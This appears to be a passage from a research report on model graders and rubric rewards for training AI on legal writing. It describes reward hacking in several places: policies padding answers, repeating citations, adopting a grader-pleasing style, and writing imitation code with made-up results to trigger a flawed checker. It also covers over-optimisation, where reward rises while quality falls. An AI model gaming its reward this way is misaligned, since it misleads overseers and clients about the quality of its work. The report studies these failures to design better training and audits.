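Huang and colleagues also trained legal reward models from Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs. A version that gives each answer a number scored 73.0%, less than the untrained model, while one that writes out its verdict scored 79.0%. Showing the untrained model the reference answer raised its score to 82.3%.

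### What a reference answer adds

With the reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 86.85% to 91.81% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. The gains were largest on decisions, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. Nearly half of those pairs concern prison terms, and the reference answer gives the term the court imposed, so a grader only has to subtract to find the closer prediction.

References helped less with writing. Claude rose from 82.7% to 85.5%, but GPT-4o fell from 68.6% to 65.3% and Kimi K2.5 from 71.8% to 66.5%. A good indictment can differ from the reference in structure and emphasis, so a grader that rewards resemblance may choose the wrong one. Having the grader write its own rubric first did not help much either. GPT-5.2 gained 0.2 points, but Claude lost 0.9 and Kimi K2.5 lost 8.8. Huang and colleagues suspect that such rubrics list generic criteria, such as clarity and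 completeness, and miss the legal issues.

### Why the real accuracy is probably lower

LegalRewardBench leaves out the pairs on which Gemini and the students preferred different answers. Some of these pairs involved contested questions, and on others a model grader was wrong. Suppose Gemini had scored 1,000 pairs and the students had rejected 200 of its preferences. Gemini would have agreed with the students on 80% of the original pairs, but it would match the labels on 100% of the remaining 800. Other models' scores are probably inflated too, to the extent that they make the same mistakes as Gemini.

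The remaining labels are open to dispute. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% without ties. Claude agreed with the labels more often than the annotators agreed with each other, perhaps because it graded more carefully than the students or because its way of applying a rubric is closer to Gemini's.

Agreement was highest for writing, at 96.2%, even though lawyers tend to disagree most about long documents. But for these tasks the annotators could read Gemini's explanation of its scores, and people who have read the same explanation are more likely to reach the same verdict. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the writing labels are right.

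The required gap in scores also makes the pairs easier to grade than those late in training, when one policy produces several outputs of similar quality. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) hints at the difficulty of such close comparisons. A model grader and professional lawyers scored the same answers to 50 Bengali legal questions. Both ranked Llama 3 70B last, but the grader ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyers ranked it second.

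Huang and colleagues also tested graders on outputs from a single model. Qwen3-4B answered each question in two other collections of legal tasks four times, and a grader picked one answer. The average score was 51.0 with a single answer, 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 picked, and 50.9 when an older Skywork model picked. The ten graders ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98. So accuracy on clear pairs predicts usefulness on closer ones, at least for a small model whose four answers may still differ a good deal. How much a perfect grader would have raised the average score is unknown.

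### Length and tone

A grader may score well by favoring a trait that good answers tend to have, such as length. In LegalRewardBench, the preferred answers are on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long in decision tasks. A program that always chose the longer answer would probably do better than chance, so scores on LegalRewardBench cannot show whether graders are responding to length or to legal quality.

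It is also unclear whether grading on Legal Research Bench favors longer answers. Across its 13 models, those with longer answers tended to pass more questions (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Yet GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with 2,320, and the attorneys' reference answers averaged 536. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, partly to rule out a preference for length in the grader. The grader's scores correlated with theirs at 0.45 for consistency with the facts and up to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict. But Klein and Hart found that experts' grades can also rise with length, so this agreement doesn't rule out such a preference.

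Researchers can isolate the effect of length by changing only the length of an answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with general text. Three of its five graders preferred padded versions (scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference), while Claude slightly preferred the shorter originals (−0.12). All of these graders also rated a complete answer above one cut short in at least 88% of cases, so they could distinguish quality from length to some extent.

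Reward models differ in whether they favor wordy or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could choose correct solutions to mathematics problems over incorrect ones. One built on DeBERTa, an older language model, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 56.2% of the time when it was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. A trainer therefore has to measure the particular grader's preference, which may be different for legal text.

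Nobody appears to have measured whether graders reward a confident tone in legal writing, where dropping the word "probably" can make a correct answer wrong. A simple test would be to change "the tenant will probably recover the deposit" to "the tenant will recover the deposit" and see whether the score rises.

### A grader's own answers

Huang and colleagues looked for self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. Every model they listed preferred its own answers less often than the labels did, and they conclude that self-preference is not a major problem in their collection.

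The calculation can hide it, however. Suppose the labels prefer a model's own answer in a share g of pairs, and the model errs at random in a share e. It will then choose its own answer in g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e of the pairs, and the difference is

e(1 − 2g)

If a strong model's answers win 80% of the time and it misjudges 15% of pairs, it will pick its own answers 71% of the time without any bias, a difference of −9 points. A model could therefore moderately prefer its own answers and still show a negative difference.

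Drozdov and colleagues also report that graders were not lenient toward models from their own developer. Their evidence is that each grader agreed least with the attorneys on answers by those models. But a grader that was too generous to those models would also disagree with the attorneys, so low agreement does not rule out leniency.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides a better test, in medicine. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give the same answer, which controls for the answer's quality. Every grader favoured its own answers. Hiding which model had written them removed only about 8% of the effect, so the graders seem to respond to the text itself. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. On general text, *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the opposite in Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude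 graders also tended to favour other models from their own families.

GRPO would cancel out a bonus that the grader gave equally to every output of one policy, as it does uniform harshness, but not a bonus for wording that resembles the grader's own, because that bonus would differ between outputs.

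## What training does to a grader's errors

A trainer can measure a grader's accuracy before training, but the policy's outputs change during training, which changes how much harm the grader's errors do. Random errors only add noise to the rewards, but when errors depend on something the policy controls, such as a memorandum's headings or tone, the policy can get higher rewards without improving.

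### Random errors

Suppose a grader accepts correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If an accepted output gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, correct outputs earn t on average and wrong ones earn f. The expected reward gap is

t − f

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the gap is 0.6. Correct outputs still get higher rewards on average, so training still favours them, but it progresses more slowly. If t equals f, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if t is smaller than f, training favours wrong outputs.

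With GRPO, the slowdown also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a share c of its outputs is correct, the average reward is q = f + (t − f)c. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct output then exceeds that of a wrong one by

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

When half the outputs are correct, this difference is 1.2 with the imperfect grader and 2.0 with a perfect one. When only a tenth are correct, the figures are 1.4 and 3.3. Random errors do more harm on hard tasks because most of the outputs the grader accepts on those tasks are wrong.

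Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the gap t − f affects training with GRPO. Their model predicts that with any positive gap, a long enough run reaches the same accuracy as one with a perfect grader. They tested the theory by flipping rewards at random while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

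The type of error mattered as well as the size of the gap. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that with a gap of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another study from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, about four points less than without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

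A trainer who knows t and f can correct for random errors. In their work on noisy verifiers, Cai and colleagues replaced each reward r with (r − f)/(t − f). With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an accepted output gets 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33, so correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. In mathematics, with noise that the researchers had added themselves, this brought the results close to those of training with clean rewards. (Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction must come after GRPO's own normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.)

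### A style that the grader likes

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of memoranda in a certain style, whether their legal conclusions are right or wrong. The style might include a heading for every issue, a table of authorities and a confident summary. These memoranda earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for plain correct ones and 0.2 for plain wrong ones, so training moves the policy toward the style. Within that style, right conclusions earn no more than wrong ones, so nothing pushes the policy to get the law right.

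The table shows what happens to the grader's accuracy as the style spreads, if it is equally common among right and wrong memoranda:

| Memoranda in the style | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 80.5% | 23.5% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 85% | 55% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Before training, when one memorandum in twenty has the style, a test would show a gap of 0.57 and no sign of a problem. Correcting for the average error rates would not help either. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the correction raises an average reward of 0.9 to 1.17, which is still more than the 1.0 for a plain correct memorandum.

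The effect on accuracy depends on whether the style leaves room for sound legal work. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this with sums of decimal numbers. They altered a program that contained every answer so that it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its solutions with it and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the unaltered program, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code and made up the result, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

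The grader's initial error rate did not predict how badly training would go. Accuracy stalled when the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. A grader that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. By analogy, a legal grader that accepts overconfident advice but not overcautious advice could do more harm than one that accepts both.

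False rejections were less harmful. When Egashira and colleagues' program rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A legal grader that wrongly rejects answers in a particular format would probably teach the policy to avoid that format, which wastes some training but need not make its legal analysis worse.

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the outputs that trigger it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a model grader to study when policies discover them. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment of this kind, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. A short run may therefore end before the policy finds a flaw. By contrast, Sahoo and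 Shenk's reward was based entirely on exploitable features (citations, jargon and length), and the policy began exploiting it almost at once.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers knew about this problem before they used rubrics as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies on a learned reward model and measured their quality with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as training continued, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This is over-optimization, in which a policy trains on a proxy reward for so long that the quality the proxy is meant to measure declines.

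Two 2026 studies from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, found the same pattern with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades did not affect training, used the same rubrics to grade the policy's outputs on 300 test prompts.

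With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among criteria that the weak grader had just begun to mark as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak grader.

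HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, gave similar results. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader still improved the model overall, but one could not tell from the training reward when to stop.

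Yang and colleagues saw a much steeper decline on science questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked its answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, all of Qwen's science answers ran to the length limit, and much of their text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

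Neither study used legal tasks, and both trained on collections of rubrics generated largely by models, so their percentages do not apply to law. The mechanism probably does, because a legal grader also has to decide whether a text satisfies a written criterion. In the Stanford students' experiment on LAB, one model graded both training and test outputs, a setup that hid the decline in the medical runs. Harvey and Baseten's run lasted only 40 steps, while the independent scores in medicine and science peaked between steps 200 and 250. Steps differ in size between experiments, but a longer legal run might have shown a decline.

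### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A rising rubric score can mislead because the grader credits a criterion that the output does not satisfy, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of misreading. The table illustrates each with an invented criterion for the memorandum on the tenant's deposit:

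| Misreading | Share | Criterion | Text that the grader wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the deadline for returning the deposit and the event that starts it | "The landlord had 30 days to return the deposit." |
| Filling in what is missing | 34.6% | Explains why a precedent applies despite its different facts | "This precedent controls." |
| Matching only the topic | 29.4% | States that the landlord can keep the last two weeks' rent only if he looked for a new tenant | "Unpaid rent can be an issue when a tenant leaves early." |

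The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better grader would therefore make far fewer of them. Splitting the first criterion into one for the deadline and one for the event might also help, because a grader could no longer give full credit to an answer that met only half of it.

A rubric can also omit a criterion that matters. Suppose a memorandum satisfies all three criteria in the table and then adds that the landlord owes the tenant three times her deposit, although the statute allows this only if he acted in bad faith. If no criterion covers damages, even a perfect grader will give full marks to advice that could lead the tenant to reject a fair settlement.

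Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6 but lowered factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9.

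This may be because criteria that reward the presence of something held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about accuracy or things to avoid held 8.6%. Adding text can satisfy the first group, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers also contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the panel had instructions to watch for padding and false claims when grading without a rubric, which may have strengthened its preference for the shorter answers. Even so, a large drop in factual correctness would matter to any client.

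LAB's criteria also mostly check whether particular content is present, so a policy trained on them has the same incentive to add text. A stronger grader would apply the criteria more accurately, but the incentive would remain.

### Several graders and the errors they share

One remedy for misreading is to use graders from different developers, since one may catch what another misses. *Judging the Judges* tested this with medical and science rubrics. With the same rubrics, the policy scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, depending on which of five graders was used in training. The untrained model scored 0.257. The gap between the best and worst graders was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

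Averaging ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not help, since the policy scored 0.307, between its scores with each grader alone. The researchers then tried two refinements. The first gave less weight to a grader that was less certain, measured by how widely its probabilities were spread across the possible ratings from 1 to 5. The second applied when the two graders' ratings differed by more than about 1.2 points. It gave the output the average reward of its group, which removed that output from the update.

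| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted by certainty, without outputs on which they disagree | 0.364 |

Leaving out the contested outputs produced the gain. But the researchers used 1,000 of the test questions to choose the disagreement threshold. When they compared thresholds, slightly higher and lower ones both did worse than no filter. The improvement in medicine may therefore be partly luck. The improvement in science was too small to distinguish from chance.

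Law has many cases in which one grader may be right to disagree with the other. If only one grader detects that a memorandum misstates a precedent, the filter would discard the memorandum instead of penalising it, and the policy would learn nothing from the correct grade. *Judging the Judges* warns of the same problem with safety issues in medicine. A trainer could send outputs on which the graders disagree to a lawyer, whose verdict would be more useful there than on outputs that are easy for both graders to assess.

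The filter also cannot remove errors that the graders share. Suppose two graders each accept or reject memoranda and are each wrong about 20% of them:

| | How often they agree | How often both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% |
| 20% errors each, independent | 68% | 4% |
| 20% errors each, on the same memoranda | 100% | 20% |

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they may all make the same errors. For example, if a state has just shortened the deadline for returning deposits from 30 days to 14, graders trained on older texts would all accept a memorandum that gives 30 days. Adding more of these graders would only produce a larger majority for the wrong answer. To detect the error, the trainer needs a source that the graders lack, such as the current statute or a lawyer who knows it.

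Language models appear to share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as graders provided about as much information as two independent graders. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. On a different set of answers, each scored only about 80 out of 100 against human experts on macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. The two measures are not directly comparable, and human experts also disagree with each other, but the models' near-unanimity clearly did not guarantee that experts would agree. The strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

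### Hiding criteria and stopping early

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of the criteria when calculating the reward at each training step. They score all outputs for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Every criterion keeps its relative importance on average, but an output that depends on one criterion for its advantage gets an unreliable reward. An output that is better on many criteria usually scores well whichever ones remain.

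The table shows Claude's scores, in percent, for Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a model about one point better in medicine and ten points better in science than continuing with half the criteria hidden. Hiding criteria is therefore most useful to a trainer who cannot tell when the model has peaked. Hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

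Hiding criteria at random works less well when they overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and the software hides each independently with a probability of 50%, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further. A legal rubric may need this, since the Crestview rubric has several criteria for each planted issue. But hiding criteria cannot make up for any that are missing from the rubric.

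Early stopping requires a grader that did not supply the rewards. The trainer uses this grader to score the policy at regular intervals and keeps the version that scores best. The grader can cost more per output because it marks far fewer outputs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

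Both signals can miss a flaw in the rubric. With the strong grader, the panel's rubric score kept improving until late in training, but the panel preferred the untrained model when grading without the rubric. Anyone training a model for legal work who wants to detect omissions therefore needs some checks without the rubric, preferably by lawyers who judge whether they could send the memorandum to a client.

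### Correct answers and unsupported claims

Where a legal question has a settled answer, rewarding that answer separately can counteract a grader's preference for style. Suppose the trainer adds 0.5 to the reward of every memorandum with the right conclusion. In the earlier example, a plain correct memorandum now averages 1.3, while a wrong one in the favoured style still averages 0.9 and so no longer scores higher. The style will probably spread anyway, because a memorandum that combines it with the right conclusion averages 1.4.

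Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they used the accurate program for some training steps and the altered one for the rest. Using the accurate program every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off too low, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger while also learning to solve the problems. With 256 outputs per step and 500 steps, using the accurate program even every tenth step requires 12,800 reliable verdicts. A program can supply that many verdicts on filing deadlines, but a panel of lawyers could hardly do so for memoranda. The term also leaves the reasoning unchecked.

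A penalty for unsupported claims addresses one common omission from rubrics. Suppose each criterion is worth w points, and a speculative paragraph has a 10% chance of satisfying another criterion and a 90% chance of being unsupported. With a penalty of c for an unsupported claim, the paragraph changes the expected reward by

0.1w − 0.9c

If a risk has a 10% chance of being real, mentioning it lowers the expected score once the penalty for a false claim, c, exceeds one ninth of the reward for a correct one, w. For a risk with a 50% chance of being real, the penalty would have to exceed w. A penalty between w/9 and w would discourage wild guesses while still allowing warnings that a client would want to hear. If the penalty is too high, the policy may learn to leave out doubtful but important risks, so the grader should not count a clearly labelled possibility as a false claim.

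Such a penalty works only if the grader can tell which claims lack support, and models often miss citations to the wrong page. The penalty's weight also matters. The rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues already had some criteria about accuracy and fabrication, but satisfaction of the criteria about errors and things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, while satisfaction of the others rose by about 15 points. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria about errors and things to avoid, or giving them more weight, but did not test either change.

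A length penalty is simpler. In *Judging the Judges*, it shortened the average answer of a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, and the medical score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. A shorter memorandum has less room for padding but can still contain a false statement about damages.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing rubrics before training begins. For the deposit memorandum, that could mean adding a criterion about damages as soon as someone notices the false claim. A lawyer would then need to check the criterion, because a rubric with the wrong rule on damages would reward the mistake every time.

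## What grading costs, and how to divide it between machines and lawyers

Even a small training run needs more grades than lawyers could reasonably supply. Trainers therefore have to decide how to divide lawyers' time between tasks such as grading memoranda and repairing rubrics.

### Counting the grades

Sahoo and Shenk's run that taught a model to pile up citations and jargon took about 4.2 hours on one graphics processor. Each of its 476 steps used four prompts with eight outputs each, so the run needed 476 × 4 × 8 = 15,232 rewards, which a program supplied almost instantly.

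If the outputs had been memoranda and lawyers had spent an assumed 15 minutes grading each one, the grading would have taken 3,808 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more lawyers helps only up to a point, because they must grade one step's outputs before the policy can generate the next step's. Thirty-two lawyers working in parallel would still need 119 hours, or three working weeks. At the same rate, lawyers would need 1.3 million hours to grade the roughly 5.3 million outputs in DeepSeek-AI's run.

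If the lawyers marked 60 criteria per output, as in Harvey's LAB, the small run would need about 914,000 judgments. To stay within 15 minutes per output, they would have to make each judgment in 15 seconds.

### Pricing them

Mercor recruits specialists who write tasks for AI models and grade the results. Its page *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* offers $55 to $150 or more an hour, depending on specialty and experience. The top of the market is higher. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) advertises up to $400 an hour for someone with an active US licence. The table uses Mercor's range:

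| Who grades the 15,232 outputs | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, one overall grade | 15 minutes per output | $209,000–$571,000 |
| Lawyers, 60 criteria | One minute per criterion | $838,000–$2.3 million |
| Model grader, 60 criteria | 5,000 tokens per criterion | $1,500–$6,400 |

The model's price comes from Vals AI's leaderboard of November 2026. Dividing the cost of a test by the tokens it used gives about $0.34 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $1.39 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages for agents performing tasks, so a grader's price may differ. The 5,000 tokens per criterion allow for rereading a memorandum of roughly 3,000 words. A grader that reasons at length before each verdict would cost more, and one that marks all 60 criteria in a single reading would cost less. The lawyers' figures exclude the recruiter's fee.

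Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, lawyers cost at least ten times as much as model graders. In one real run, a model grader cost far less than estimated. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash graded replies to general instructions over a 50-step run for about $12. The batch sizes imply 12,800 outputs, or about a tenth of a cent per grade, but the rubrics averaged only 7.4 criteria.

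Lawyers can also be much cheaper than the table suggests. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Chinese legal questions, paid experts about $1.50 per question to grade answers. At that price, 15,232 grades would cost at most $23,000. Those experts had a finished rubric, which probably saved them a lot of time.

Even with enough money, it may not be possible to hire enough lawyers. In Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI"), Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. Paying for human grading also doesn't guarantee that a human does it. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman says the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

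### Three uses of a lawyer's hour

At the assumed pace, a lawyer grades four outputs an hour, which is half of one GRPO group. Those grades can't be reused in the next run, because the policy will produce different outputs.

A rubric, unlike a grade, can be reused for new answers to the same prompt. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, that each item in PLawBench took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. An expert could grade 12 answers in that time, so if the policy produces eight answers each time it attempts a prompt, the rubric saves time from the second attempt onward. Sahoo and Shenk's policy attempted each of 476 prompts four times. Writing rubrics for all of them would take 1,428 hours, well under half the time experts would need to grade every answer, and a second run could reuse the rubrics if the law had not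 changed.

The advantage shrinks for long rubrics. PLawBench averages about 15 criteria per item. At the same pace, a rubric with 60 criteria would take 12 hours and pay off only after 49 outputs, more than the 32 that each prompt produced in that run. (Grading an output that thoroughly by hand would take longer than 15 minutes too, which moves the balance back toward the rubric.)

Chen and colleagues paid three experts to work in turn on the reference answer and rubric for each question. Each expert received $44 to $74 per question, and the total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. The researchers tested the rubrics on outputs from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or the scores hardly differed, they fixed the rubric or dropped the question. This left 649 questions at a cost of at least $237 each. The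 filter suits training because a rubric that cannot separate a strong model from a weak one would give GRPO little training signal. But it could also discard a correct rubric on a point that the large model gets wrong.

In an audit, a lawyer regrades a sample of the outputs that a model grader has already scored. This produces few new rewards, but the trainer can learn from it whether thousands of the model grader's rewards are reliable. The first hours of an audit are therefore more useful than the same hours spent grading, provided the trainer is willing to stop or change the run when the result is bad.

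### Letting a model write the rubric

If a model could both write and apply the rubric, a lawyer would have more time for audits. The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine, where Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, trained three small models on health conversations without human answers or rubrics. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote eight outputs. A frozen copy of the model from before this training combined them into one answer and derived at least five yes-or-no criteria from it. GPT-4o then marked each output against the criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the output met.

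The table shows scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, graded with doctors' rubrics. In the last column, GPT-4o judged only whether an output was equivalent to the combined answer.

| Policy | Untrained | Model's own rubrics | Doctors' rubrics | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

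Jayalath and colleagues conclude that the model-written rubrics performed about as well as the doctors' rubrics on two of the three trained models. The model-written rubrics did better on the third, Gemma. GPT-4o graded both the training and test outputs, so some of the gains over the untrained models may reflect GPT-4o's grading biases, but this applies to both kinds of rubric.

Law could turn out differently because the criteria come from a combined answer, which draws on the eight outputs and what the frozen model already knows. That can be enough to correct a slip. On about 1% of mathematics problems, the combined answer was right although all eight outputs were wrong, and in the published example the outputs had made different arithmetic mistakes. Much health advice is the same in most countries and appears in many texts. By contrast, if all eight legal memoranda give an outdated deadline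 for returning deposits, the rubric will require that deadline.

Combining outputs also favours agreement, which is a poor guide where lawyers legitimately differ. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar examination essays in which three examiners split over a point that the official grading rules left open. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. A model that writes rubrics might well have the same tendency.

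Models do less well when their rubrics are compared directly with experts' rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics models wrote without examples had little wording in common with human ones, even on HealthBench, and were only moderately similar in meaning. The result from *Compute as Teacher* suggests that a rubric can train a model well without resembling an expert's. In law, however, Huang and colleagues found that graders did not consistently benefit from writing their own rubrics, which tended to miss the legal issues.

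A sensible compromise is for a lawyer to write the reference answer and a model to draft the rubric from it. Gunjal and colleagues found that this method worked about as well as using rubrics written by doctors. Nagl recommends that the draft state whether each criterion comes from the task, the reference answer or the model's own assumption. The lawyer can then concentrate on the assumptions and on alternative solutions that the reference leaves out. It is still unclear whether this saves much time in law.

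### Designing an audit

Suppose a lawyer and a model grader each decide whether a memorandum is good enough to send to a client, and the trainer wants to know how often they agree. For a random sample, the number of outputs needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected agreement rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. An expected rate of 80% is realistic, since Chen and colleagues' grader agreed with experts on 79.4% of criteria. The formula then gives:

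| Margin of error | Outputs to regrade | Lawyer hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 16 |
| 5 points | 246 | 62 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 384 |

The audit in the middle row costs about $3,400 to $9,200 at Mercor's rates. Running it at the start and every 100 steps would take about 308 hours over the run, or 8% of the time needed to grade everything.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, so the sample should include at most one output per prompt. Eight memoranda on the same prompt are likely to share a mistake that the grader misses every time. If the trainer drew all eight outputs from each of 31 prompts, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 248 outputs would provide about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to almost 9 points.

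The lawyer should grade before seeing the model's verdict, because graders drift toward a grade they already know. A second lawyer should grade some of the same outputs to show how often lawyers agree with each other. If they agree 83% of the time, a model that agrees with them 80% of the time is close to the human level, but if they agree 95% of the time, it is well short. Examination boards also mix in answers with known grades to catch examiners whose standards drift. The same check would expose a contractor who pastes memoranda into a chatbot instead of grading them.

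An agreement rate measures how well a grader performs on one set of outputs, so the sample has to come from the current policy. The model that Hu and colleagues trained came to inflate its reward by repeating citations, and an audit at the start of training would hardly have caught this. The trainer has to draw new samples during training and whenever the grader changes. Two audits of 246 outputs each would usually reveal a fall in agreement from 80% to 70%, but a fall to 75% could easily be chance.

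Random samples often miss rare errors, and training will make those errors more common if the grader rewards them. If one output in 1,000 contains advice that could ruin a client, a sample of 246 has a 78% chance of including none. At one in 200, the chance is still 29%. If the sample contains no such errors, the trainer can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

The agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a disastrous one. Nagl cites a Polish study in which a language model wrote three draft rulings for the examination of a public procurement appeals board. A model grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three such outputs in a sample of 246 would lower the agreement rate by only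 about one percentage point.

Trainers should therefore add a second, deliberately selected sample. It could include the highest-scoring outputs, unusually long ones, and memoranda to which a lawyer has added a serious mistake, such as an invented precedent or a missed limitation period. Trainers must exclude these outputs when calculating the agreement rate, because they are not typical.

### Four tasks

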